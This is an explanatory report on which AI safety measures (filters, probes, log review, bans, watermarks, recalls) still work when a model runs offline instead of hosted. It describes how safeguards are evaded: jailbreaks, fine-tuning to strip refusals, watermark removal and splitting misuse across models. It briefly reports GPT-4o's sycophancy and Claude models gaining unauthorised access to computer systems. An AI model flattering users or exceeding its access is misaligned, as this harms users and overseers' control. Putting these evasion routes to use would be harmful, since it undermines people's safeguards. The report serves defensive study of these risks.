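# Which AI safety strategies need the provider to watch the model in use, and which still work offline

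## What a provider can see and do when it runs the model itself

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude reach the public in two main ways. In hosted deployment, the provider (the organisation that trained the model) runs it on computers it controls and answers requests over a network. In the other, somebody else runs the model and the provider sees nothing of what happens there. This is usually called offline deployment, although the machines may well have an internet connection.

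Much of what AI companies do for safety happens while a model is in use. They filter requests, ban people who abuse the service and fix faults as they find them. These measures require the company to run the model itself, but many capable models are now free for anyone to download. How much safety remains when people run a model themselves depends on what a provider can do when it hosts the model, and which of those abilities it loses.

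### Weights, training and inference

A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on a cheap external drive. Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference. One graphics processor with 80 GB of memory is enough to do this with gpt-oss-120b. For the bigger Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) put the minimum in *Beyond Release* at eight such processors, which cost at least $200,000 without the server.

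In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model works through trillions of fragments of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, and it shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The company trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing than pretraining, and anyone who holds the weights can do it, even if they lack the resources to build the model themselves.

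### Six powers of a hosting provider

A provider that hosts the model can see requests, answers, and the model's internal states, and can know who the user is. It can also block an answer, change the model, or withdraw it.

Requests and answers pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can read and store them, within the limits it has promised its customers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, by default stores prompts and answers for at least 30 days on its most capable models, a group that began in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Somebody preparing a cyberattack can split the work into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the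 case of a thief with a customer's stolen login, whose requests may look ordinary until someone compares them with that customer's normal traffic.

A provider that hosts a model can inspect its internal states, the intermediate numbers the model computes between request and answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* includes tools for doing this among its monitoring methods, alongside checks on inputs, outputs and written reasoning. The provider can also alter the internal states. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would make the model less useful for building rival language models, partly through steering vectors, which are numbers that push the internal states in a chosen direction. The change would have been invisible to users. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the announcement, which estimated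 that about 0.03% of traffic would be affected, and reports that Anthropic soon replaced the hidden version with an open switch to a weaker model. The episode helps explain why some customers prefer to run a model themselves.

A provider can block an answer only if a program checks the exchange as it happens. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of danger in requests and answers. When one blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

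Knowledge of the user is probably the weakest of the six powers. A provider holds account and payment details, can ask for proof of identity, and can close an account at any time. But people lie about who they are and share or steal logins.

### Recalling a model: GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

The power to change or withdraw a model matters most when testing misses a fault. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it reached all users by the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. A few expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

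OpenAI then watched the model in use for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and, like the prompt change, required no action from users.

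*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The paper reports over 3 million downloads a month from a single site. OpenAI cannot change or withdraw those copies. If a fault like GPT-4o's had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, the company could have published corrected weights and asked people to switch, but anyone who missed the notice or preferred the old version would have kept it. OpenAI acknowledged at release that determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals, and that the company would have no chance to add protections or revoke access.

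The difference between hosted and open-weight models is larger for fixing faults than for finding them. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model more closely than a hosted one and may well find some faults sooner, but they can't push a fix to everyone else's copy.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

If a provider can withdraw its model, a government can order it to do so. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected partners in cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government directed the company three days after the launch to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including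 Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed the shutdown and the Commerce Department's part in it. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access.

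A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic did not think this justified a recall, because several weaker models could do the same in its own tests. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in routine coding work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported the restoration, and the Commerce Secretary confirmed to it that the controls had eased.

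The public must rely mostly on Anthropic's account of how dangerous the bypass was, because the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. The withdrawal clearly took effect worldwide within about a day. One of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had released earlier Kimi models with open weights. A directive could stop Moonshot from offering those earlier models, but it wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

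### Forms of deployment, from hosted to stolen

Many customers use a model through a cloud company that runs it on the provider's behalf, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does with Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that providers cannot access the accounts in which their models run. For Fable 5 and its successors, AWS stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, none of this data goes to Anthropic. This arrangement is recent, since in June 2026 AWS still required customers of certain models to let it share their data with the provider. AWS can watch how the model is used, but the provider, which knows the model best, has to rely on what AWS notices.

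Other customers insist that nobody keep their data. Under OpenAI's zero data retention, the company discards a business customer's prompts and answers once it has processed them. It can still check each exchange as it passes, but it can't compare exchanges with one another, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may show only in that comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to regain that ability without holding the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system, in testing with early customers, that looks for patterns of misuse across related exchanges and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic plans to leave the logs in storage that the customer controls, run automated checks over them, and send any warning to the customer's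 own staff. That should work well against a thief with a stolen login, but less well when the customer is the one misusing the model, since the warning goes to the customer.

It is debatable whether a provider loses more oversight by hosting a model without logs than by hosting it through a partner. A provider without logs still controls the model directly, but a partner that keeps logs can review more of the model's past use.

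Installing a model at a customer's site can further reduce what the provider sees and controls. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys Claude, the company has no visibility, no technical means of control and no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The claim served Anthropic's case, which followed the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) also reports the government's position that Anthropic could control how the military uses its technology. A provider can keep some control over an installed model through a contract or a technical device, but it has to arrange this beforehand.

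In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places the critical boundary at public download, after which developers can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a provider can still stop offering the download, which slows the spread without affecting existing copies.

Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the provider hasn't prepared for it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats a developer whose weights leak like one that publishes them, because neither can shut down what others build. A model can also leak before its planned release, as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reportedly did, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

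Against the six powers, the forms of deployment line up roughly like this:

| Form of deployment | See requests and answers | See internal states | Block an answer | Know the user | Change the model | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | Yes, and store them | Yes | Yes | As far as account checks reach | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted by a cloud partner (AWS terms) | Partner only | Partner only | Through the partner | Mainly the partner | Through the partner | Through the partner |
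| Hosted without stored logs | Only as they pass | Only as they pass | Yes | As far as account checks reach | Yes | Yes |
| Installed at a customer's site | No | No | Only if the customer runs the filter | The organisation, not the person | Only if the customer installs the update | Only by prior arrangement |
| Downloaded | No | No | No | No | New versions only; old copies remain | No, but can end further downloads |
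| Stolen | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### Three sources of harm

How much a lost power matters depends on where the harm comes from. The most familiar source is a malicious user, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon. In a hosted deployment, this user has to get past the provider's safeguards. Offline, the same user can also be the operator, who runs the model and can remove any filter or refusal. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

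Harm can also come from an operator who is merely careless. A hospital or a small software firm may run a downloaded model without the filters that the provider wraps around its own service. It may fine-tune the model on innocent data and weaken its refusals without noticing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) classes this as an accident rather than misuse. The operator may also never install a corrected version. When the provider hosts the model, it handles most of this itself, so a customer's negligence does less damage.

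A model can also misbehave without being asked to. GPT-4o's flattery was a mild example. More serious were the three incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In such cases, it helps if the provider can see the model's reasoning and internal states and can stop the model, whereas checking a user's identity does not help.

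Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because, they argue, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They may be right about how often models misbehave, but when a model runs offline, only its operator is in a position to notice misbehavior. Honest operators have every reason to want to catch it, unlike people who downloaded the model to do harm.

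## How to test whether a safety strategy depends on the provider

When a model runs offline, most of the hosting provider's powers pass to the operator. Whether a safety strategy still works therefore depends on which powers it uses, who holds them now, and whether the new holder wants to use them. This can be tested in four steps.

1. State the claim. Write down the harm that the strategy should prevent and whose conduct it guards against: a malicious user, a careless operator or the model itself. "We monitor usage" is too vague to test. "We notice customers who are preparing a cyberattack and close their accounts before they finish" is specific enough.
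2. List every power that the strategy uses while the model runs, such as reading requests or blocking answers. Work that the provider finished before release, such as training, uses none.
3. Strike out the powers that the provider lacks in the deployment at hand. Beside each, note who holds it instead. Sometimes nobody does: once people have downloaded a model, no one can compare requests across all its users or correct every copy at once.
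4. Ask whether the claim still follows for an ordinary user who runs the model as it comes, for a careless fine-tuner who retrains it for some innocent purpose, and for a determined attacker who retrains it to remove its safeguards.

Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to actors whose money, data and computing match a developer's. They point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. A safeguard that only experts can remove may therefore stop working against everyone after one expert has removed it.

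The test has four possible results. A strategy *holds unchanged* when it uses no power over the running model and nobody can undo it by altering a copy. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences whichever model the customer consulted. A strategy *holds until someone changes the weights* when the provider built it into the model, as with trained refusals. It *holds only if the operator applies it* when it is a program or procedure around the model, such as a filter that the provider publishes with the weights, and it is then called operator-dependent. A strategy *fails* when it needs a power that nobody has any more, or that only the person it should stop now has. Closing an abusive customer's account fails because someone who has downloaded the model doesn't need an account. A strategy that works in hosted deployment but fails offline is provider-dependent.

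### Who has to watch

A strategy may need someone to watch the model without needing the provider to do it, and confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a monitor reads a model's written reasoning and halts the model when it seems about to break into another computer. If a hospital runs the model on its own machines, it can also run the monitor and respond to its alarms, and it knows its own staff and systems better than the provider would. The monitor is therefore operator-dependent, and a planner who classed it as provider-dependent would deprive the hospital of a defence it could have used.

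The mistake matters little when the danger is a malicious person who has downloaded the model. That person is the operator and will switch the monitor off, so the strategy fails under either reading. The mistake matters most when the danger is the model itself, because an honest operator will want to keep the monitor on.

Casper and colleagues use a shorter test to decide which safeguards their paper covers. They require that a safeguard apply to open-weight releases and that users not be able to disable it trivially. This excludes output filters, which makes sense for a paper about tampering but not for a hospital's safety plan, and they call such external tools very valuable to release alongside the weights. Tse and colleagues go further at one point, writing that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". Elsewhere they recommend publishing guard models,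 which screen prompts and answers, because these prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated misusers. They also expect monitoring to pass to download platforms and to the organisations that deploy the model. Their statement about safety training is therefore roughly right for an operator who wants to do harm, but wrong for a well-meaning one, who can still use guard models and monitoring.

How useful an operator-dependent strategy is depends on who is writing the plan. A hospital can make sure that the monitor runs, but a provider that publishes weights cannot promise that thousands of strangers will run it. Operators may also spend less on monitoring than the danger warrants, because some of the harm falls on other people, such as those whose computers the model breaks into.

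### A worked example: marking AI-written text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text that a detector can find but readers can't notice. The claim to test is that someone with the detector can tell whether a given model wrote a text. Watermarks guard against people, such as students or propagandists, who pass off the model's writing as human.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. In KGW, a widely used watermarking scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary is "green", often a quarter of it. The sampling program then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. With δ = 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 (e²) times as likely relative to the rest. If a quarter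 of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, give or take 6, so a text with 80 is almost certainly watermarked.

Watermarking during sampling depends on control of the sampling program, and the operator has that control when the model runs offline. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that the operator can then draw tokens directly from the model's probabilities, which leaves the text unmarked. This requires no retraining. The strategy therefore works offline only if the operator chooses to apply the watermark. A newspaper that wants to label its AI-written text can leave it on, and it will mark whatever reporters produce with that model, but a propagandist with a private copy will turn it off.

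A provider can instead put the watermark into the weights, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text. One method, distillation, trains a copy of the model to imitate the probabilities of a watermarked original. Another, GaussMark, uses a secret key to add small random numbers to some of the weights. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into token scores. Its detector measures how much more likely a text is under the marked model than under the unmarked original.

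A watermark in the weights doesn't require the provider to control the running model. OpenStamp still needs the provider to offer detection as a service, but that service only needs to see the text. The provider also has to keep the original weights private, so OpenStamp can't be added to a model whose original weights are already public.

The claim holds well for an ordinary user. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) compared several watermarks on 200-token texts, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. On news-style text from the model Qwen3-4B, the detector caught 98.6% of texts marked by SynthID, Google's sampling watermark. It caught 78.8% with GaussMark, 76.2% with distillation and 96.4% with MarkTune, which fine-tunes a GaussMark model to strengthen the signal. Bakshi and colleagues report at least 99% for OpenStamp.

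The loss in quality varies. Zhao and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is how poorly a larger model predicts the text; lower usually means more natural. Unmarked text scored 4.92, MarkTune 5.04 and distillation 5.54. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss when they distilled a watermark into Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity on English text rose from 3.81 to 5.39, and accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 85.0% to 82.5%.

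Compressing a model does little harm to its watermark. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, stored the weights of two OpenStamp models at lower precision, and separately deleted 30% of the weights. Detection never fell by more than four percentage points. Further training does far more damage:

| Watermark and model | Tested by | False alarms allowed | Further training | Detected before | Detected after |
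|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, Llama 2 7B | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 500 steps on general web text | 99% | 35% |
| GaussMark, Llama 2 7B | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 500 steps on general web text | 99% | 48% |
| Distilled, Llama 3.1 8B | Scharff and colleagues | 1% | German, French or mathematics | 96–99% | 14–52% |
| Distilled to resist merging, Llama 3.1 8B | Scharff and colleagues | 1% | German, French or mathematics | 96–99% | 17–54% |
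| OpenStamp, Llama 2 7B | Shekhar and colleagues | At most 1% | 500 light steps on general web text | 94.8% | 28.8% |
| OpenStamp, Mistral 7B | Shekhar and colleagues | At most 1% | 500 light steps on general web text | 85.4% | 11.6% |

A careless fine-tuner can thus lose the watermark without noticing. Scharff and colleagues used ordinary training data and did not try to remove the watermark, yet after they trained on German, detection on German text dropped from about 99% to between 14% and 17%. How much of the watermark is lost depends on the data and the training method. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a distilled model on mathematics for 2,500 steps with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and still detected the watermark in 99% of the model's general text.

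Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, also weakens the watermark. It is common, and Scharff and colleagues count over 40,000 merged models on the download site Hugging Face. They countered the weakening by simulating merges while training the watermark into the model. After an even merge of a mathematics model and a German one, they detected the watermark in 53.0% of mathematics texts, compared with 8.3% with ordinary distillation. A provider can evidently prepare for a modification it foresees, but the same preparation helped very little against plain fine-tuning, as the table shows.

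A determined attacker can easily remove most of the watermark signal. Shekhar and colleagues did so by fine-tuning on only about two million tokens, without changing the watermarked layer. The retrained models predicted a set of reference texts slightly better than before, so by that measure the removal did not reduce quality. Shekhar and colleagues also derived a mathematical upper limit on the share of marked texts the detector could miss, but in all eight cases the limit was 100%, so it does not rule out the detector missing every marked text.

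Some of the signal remained. A text from the retrained Llama model still scored higher than an unmarked one about 97.5% of the time, so a laxer threshold would catch more marked texts but also wrongly flag more unmarked ones. The texts were only 64 tokens long, and longer ones would probably be easier to detect. MarkTune may be more durable. Zhao and colleagues report that it kept substantial detection power after 1,500 steps of light fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that no watermark in the weights is known to withstand an attacker who trains a new model from scratch on the marked output.

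A watermark in the weights survives compression, but not further training or merging. A determined attacker can also attack it without the weights, by paraphrasing the model's output. When Zhao and colleagues had another model heavily paraphrase the marked Qwen texts, detection fell to 7.4% for SynthID and 25.4% for MarkTune. Anyone can do this to text from a hosted model too. It helps to run the test on the hosted deployment first, because taking the model offline doesn't weaken a strategy that already fails there.

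### Applying the test to an existing safety framework

A planner who already has a safety framework can check it item by item. Tse and colleagues did this for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They started with the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab in July 2026. Many of its protocols assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. At each of six stages, from identifying risks to governance, they looked for protocols that rely on such control, flagged those that stop working when the weights are public, and proposed versions that don't need it.

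The largest change is in risk mitigation. For models of intermediate risk, the older framework relied on identity checks for users, restrictions on the hosted model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers deploy it. Tse and colleagues drop all three because they require the developer to control the connection between user and model. They instead put more weight on what a developer does before release, such as filtering the training data, and on what platforms and deployers do afterwards.

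Other stages needed adapting more than replacing. Before an open release, a developer has to consider the many variants other people could make from the weights, whereas before a hosted release it can assess the one system it intends to run. After an open release, the developer can't observe use directly, so Tse and colleagues suggest indirect evidence: abuse of comparable hosted models, modified versions that people publish openly, and warnings shared between organisations. They admit that this doesn't replace direct observation. Internal review boards remain necessary, but companies that adapt or host the model need their own, since the developer's board has no authority over them.

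Tse and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about AI-written text as the worked example does. Operators can run a model without labelling its output, and they can remove a watermark from the weights by fine-tuning or editing them. Tse and colleagues still consider watermarks useful in practice, which is reasonable as long as the claim is about people who don't try to remove them.

They mainly test whether a protocol needs the developer. They say less about whether an operator could take the protocol over, and this gap matters most for models that misbehave on their own. Their framework leaves out loss of control, which the older framework covers, so they never work out which of the older framework's protections an honest operator could run. They come closest when they recommend that developers disclose whether a model uses extended internal reasoning, whether the safety monitor checks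 all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. An operator who has to take over the monitoring would need this information.

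## Filters, account checks and bans

A company that hosts its model has several chances to stop a customer who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack. It can turn the person away at sign-up, block the request or cut off the answer partway through. It can also find a suspicious pattern in its logs days later and close the account. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes measures like these as current or emerging practice among its members. They combine the measures because each one sometimes fails.

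### How filters, probes and log reviews work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains the classifiers that screen requests and answers. The team writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explaining the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content includes explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. The team uses the results to train the classifiers, which are also language models, to tell the two kinds apart. To cover a new danger, the team extends the list and generates more examples.

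The first version had two classifiers, one that read the request and one that read the answer as the model wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimated the chance that the finished answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set threshold. Stopping the answer in time also depends on the surrounding software. In one test, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so a tester at first seemed to have beaten the system.

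A separate classifier has to process every exchange again, which costs computing power. A probe avoids most of that cost by reusing the internal states that the model computes anyway. The simplest kind, a linear probe, estimates the probability of harm at each token as

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of internal states, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

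Google uses probes to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where averaging can hide a few harmful lines. Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens worked better. They also paired a probe with a language model, using the language model only for prompts whose probe scores fell between two thresholds. The pair sent about 8% of prompts to the language model and made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. These techniques did little against attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

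After an exchange ends, the provider can search its logs for misuse spread over many exchanges, and its staff can review what the software flags. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, authorised employees review flagged content when the automatic result is uncertain. People may judge ambiguous cases better than software, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but they are slow, and the work gives them access to customers' private material. A provider that confirms misuse can end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, report it to the police.

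### How well the filters work

The best published evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested its own filters by paying outsiders to break them. In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

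That system was a prototype, and it refused too many harmless requests to be a practical product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version focused on chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. These two increases are often quoted alongside the 3,000 hours of testing, but that testing was done on the prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

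Attackers had learned to spread harmful content across an exchange so that neither the request nor the answer looked suspicious alone. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was stronger but took 50% more compute to run, so they put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it and later replaced that first classifier with a probe. In the final design, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

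The table compares the four designs. A technique counts as a serious hole if it got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious holes found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
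| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The added computing has clearly fallen a lot, to about 1% for the final system, according to Anthropic. The gain in strength is harder to judge. Testers found one serious hole in 198,000 queries. At the rate for separate filters they would have found three or four, but chance could easily produce that difference. The tests also used different questions, rewards and guarded models. Anthropic compares the final system's false alarm rate of 0.05% with 0.38% the year before, a drop of 87%. But the separate filters in the table refused only 0.073%, so the redesign itself probably accounts for little of that drop.

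No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the earlier two-classifier design, with much effort and automated tools. The filters therefore make misuse harder but not impossible. The disguises that fool a filter also confuse the model, so attackers who use them get worse answers. One such technique cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. An attacker who has the weights and runs the model without filters doesn't need disguises and gets its full ability.

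Fable 5 has been tested more heavily. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

### Why a filter needs to know the user

Filters recognise a dangerous subject more reliably than a dangerous intention. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 70 pairs of requests about the same material, one harmful and one legitimate. For instance, requests about deploying malware and about analysing it after a break-in use similar language. The probes had been trained on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, which they separated well. With the same threshold, the probe for a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests in the pairs. A higher threshold would block fewer legitimate requests but let more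 harmful ones through.

Anthropic has the same difficulty with Fable 5. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The hardest group contains work that both attackers and defenders do. Specialists hired to test a company's defences routinely write code to exploit flaws, and only the user's identity and authorisation distinguish this from a crime. Anthropic blocks such work for everyone until it can better limit access to people it can trust.

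The company also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a deliberate safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" switched the writer to a weaker model. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut such switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests.

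A provider that can verify its users can relax the filter for some of them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens to develop vaccines. A provider could check who they are and what they are working on, give them a less restricted model and watch their accounts more closely. Identity checks can therefore reduce false alarms as well as keep people out.

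### What bans and repairs depend on

A ban works only if the provider recognises a banned customer who opens a new account. Identity checks make duplicate accounts harder to create, but the provider also needs evidence before it bans anyone, and most of that evidence comes from filters and logs.

Before a provider can fix a weakness, someone has to report it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, or the provider has to notice it in its traffic. Anthropic had the Fable 5 fix ready within 18 days of the suspension. It has since opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A provider that stores traffic can also look for accounts that used the technique before the fix, while one without logs can only prevent further use.

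Providers also have to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. Staff may then raise the result, for example because no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. By the same reasoning, the same jailbreak is more serious in an open-weight model than in a hosted one.

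### What a hosting provider still misses

Even a provider with full control of its model sees only part of what people do with it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects such difficulties from 87 papers and three workshops with about 250 participants from government, companies and universities. It surveys what practitioners find hard and does not measure how often monitoring fails.

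Many people reach a model through another company's product, which makes their use harder for the provider to monitor. If a software firm builds a tutoring app on a hosted model, the provider receives the app's requests but may not know whether a child or a teacher typed them, or what happened to the answers. The software firm knows more but may be unable to share it. Its logs may contain personal data that it cannot lawfully share without consent, or it may have promised its own customers privacy. The logs may also be spread across several systems. Even with a complete log, the provider cannot be sure what a user intended, a limit that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge for Clio, the company's tool for analysing conversations.

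Monitoring is of little use if nobody is responsible for responding to the misuse it finds. Workshop participants were also unsure who should act on an alarm, and where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Some said many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service at all.

A provider can use its logs to link several accounts to the same person, but it can't see what that person asked a competitor's model or an open-weight model at home. A careful attacker could use a hosted model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project and an offline model for the parts that a filter would block.

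Providers keep no logs for some customers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that eligible business customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention until its system of customer-held logs was ready. Anthropic accepted this temporary gap in its monitoring to keep customers who cannot let it hold their data. OpenAI similarly requires customers to set up storage they control before they can use its new monitoring system with zero data retention.

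### Which layers work offline

The test for a hosted model is whether its provider will stop most people who try to use it for a weapon or a cyberattack. When the model runs offline, the result depends on whether the operator is the attacker or wants the safeguards to work, as a hospital offering a chatbot to its staff would.

| Layer | If the operator is the attacker | If the operator is a hospital |
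|---|---|---|
| Classifier on requests and answers | Fails, because the attacker leaves it out | Works if the hospital runs a guard model |
| Probe on internal states | Fails for the same reason | Works if someone trains a probe for that model |
| Review of logs | Fails, because only the attacker has logs | Covers the hospital's own users |
| Identity checks and bans | Fail, because the attacker needs no account | Work through staff logins |
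| Quick repair | Fails, because the attacker can refuse the update | Works if the hospital learns of the hole and installs a fix |

Only the model's own training remains to stop the attacker, and it may not offer much resistance. In the automated test by Sharma and colleagues, the model without classifiers refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts, even though nobody had retrained it to remove its refusals. A provider that publishes weights therefore cannot assume that results from its hosted service, such as a 95% block rate, apply to downloaded copies of the model.

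The hospital can keep more safeguards, because anyone can download a filter known as a guard model and run it beside another model. Examples include Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion weights. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, and operators can adapt its categories of harm to their own needs, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Tse and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute both say such filters prevent accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and the institute adds that developers can build them into their products. A nurse who misuses the hospital's chatbot has no access to the server, so the nurse cannot switch the filter off.

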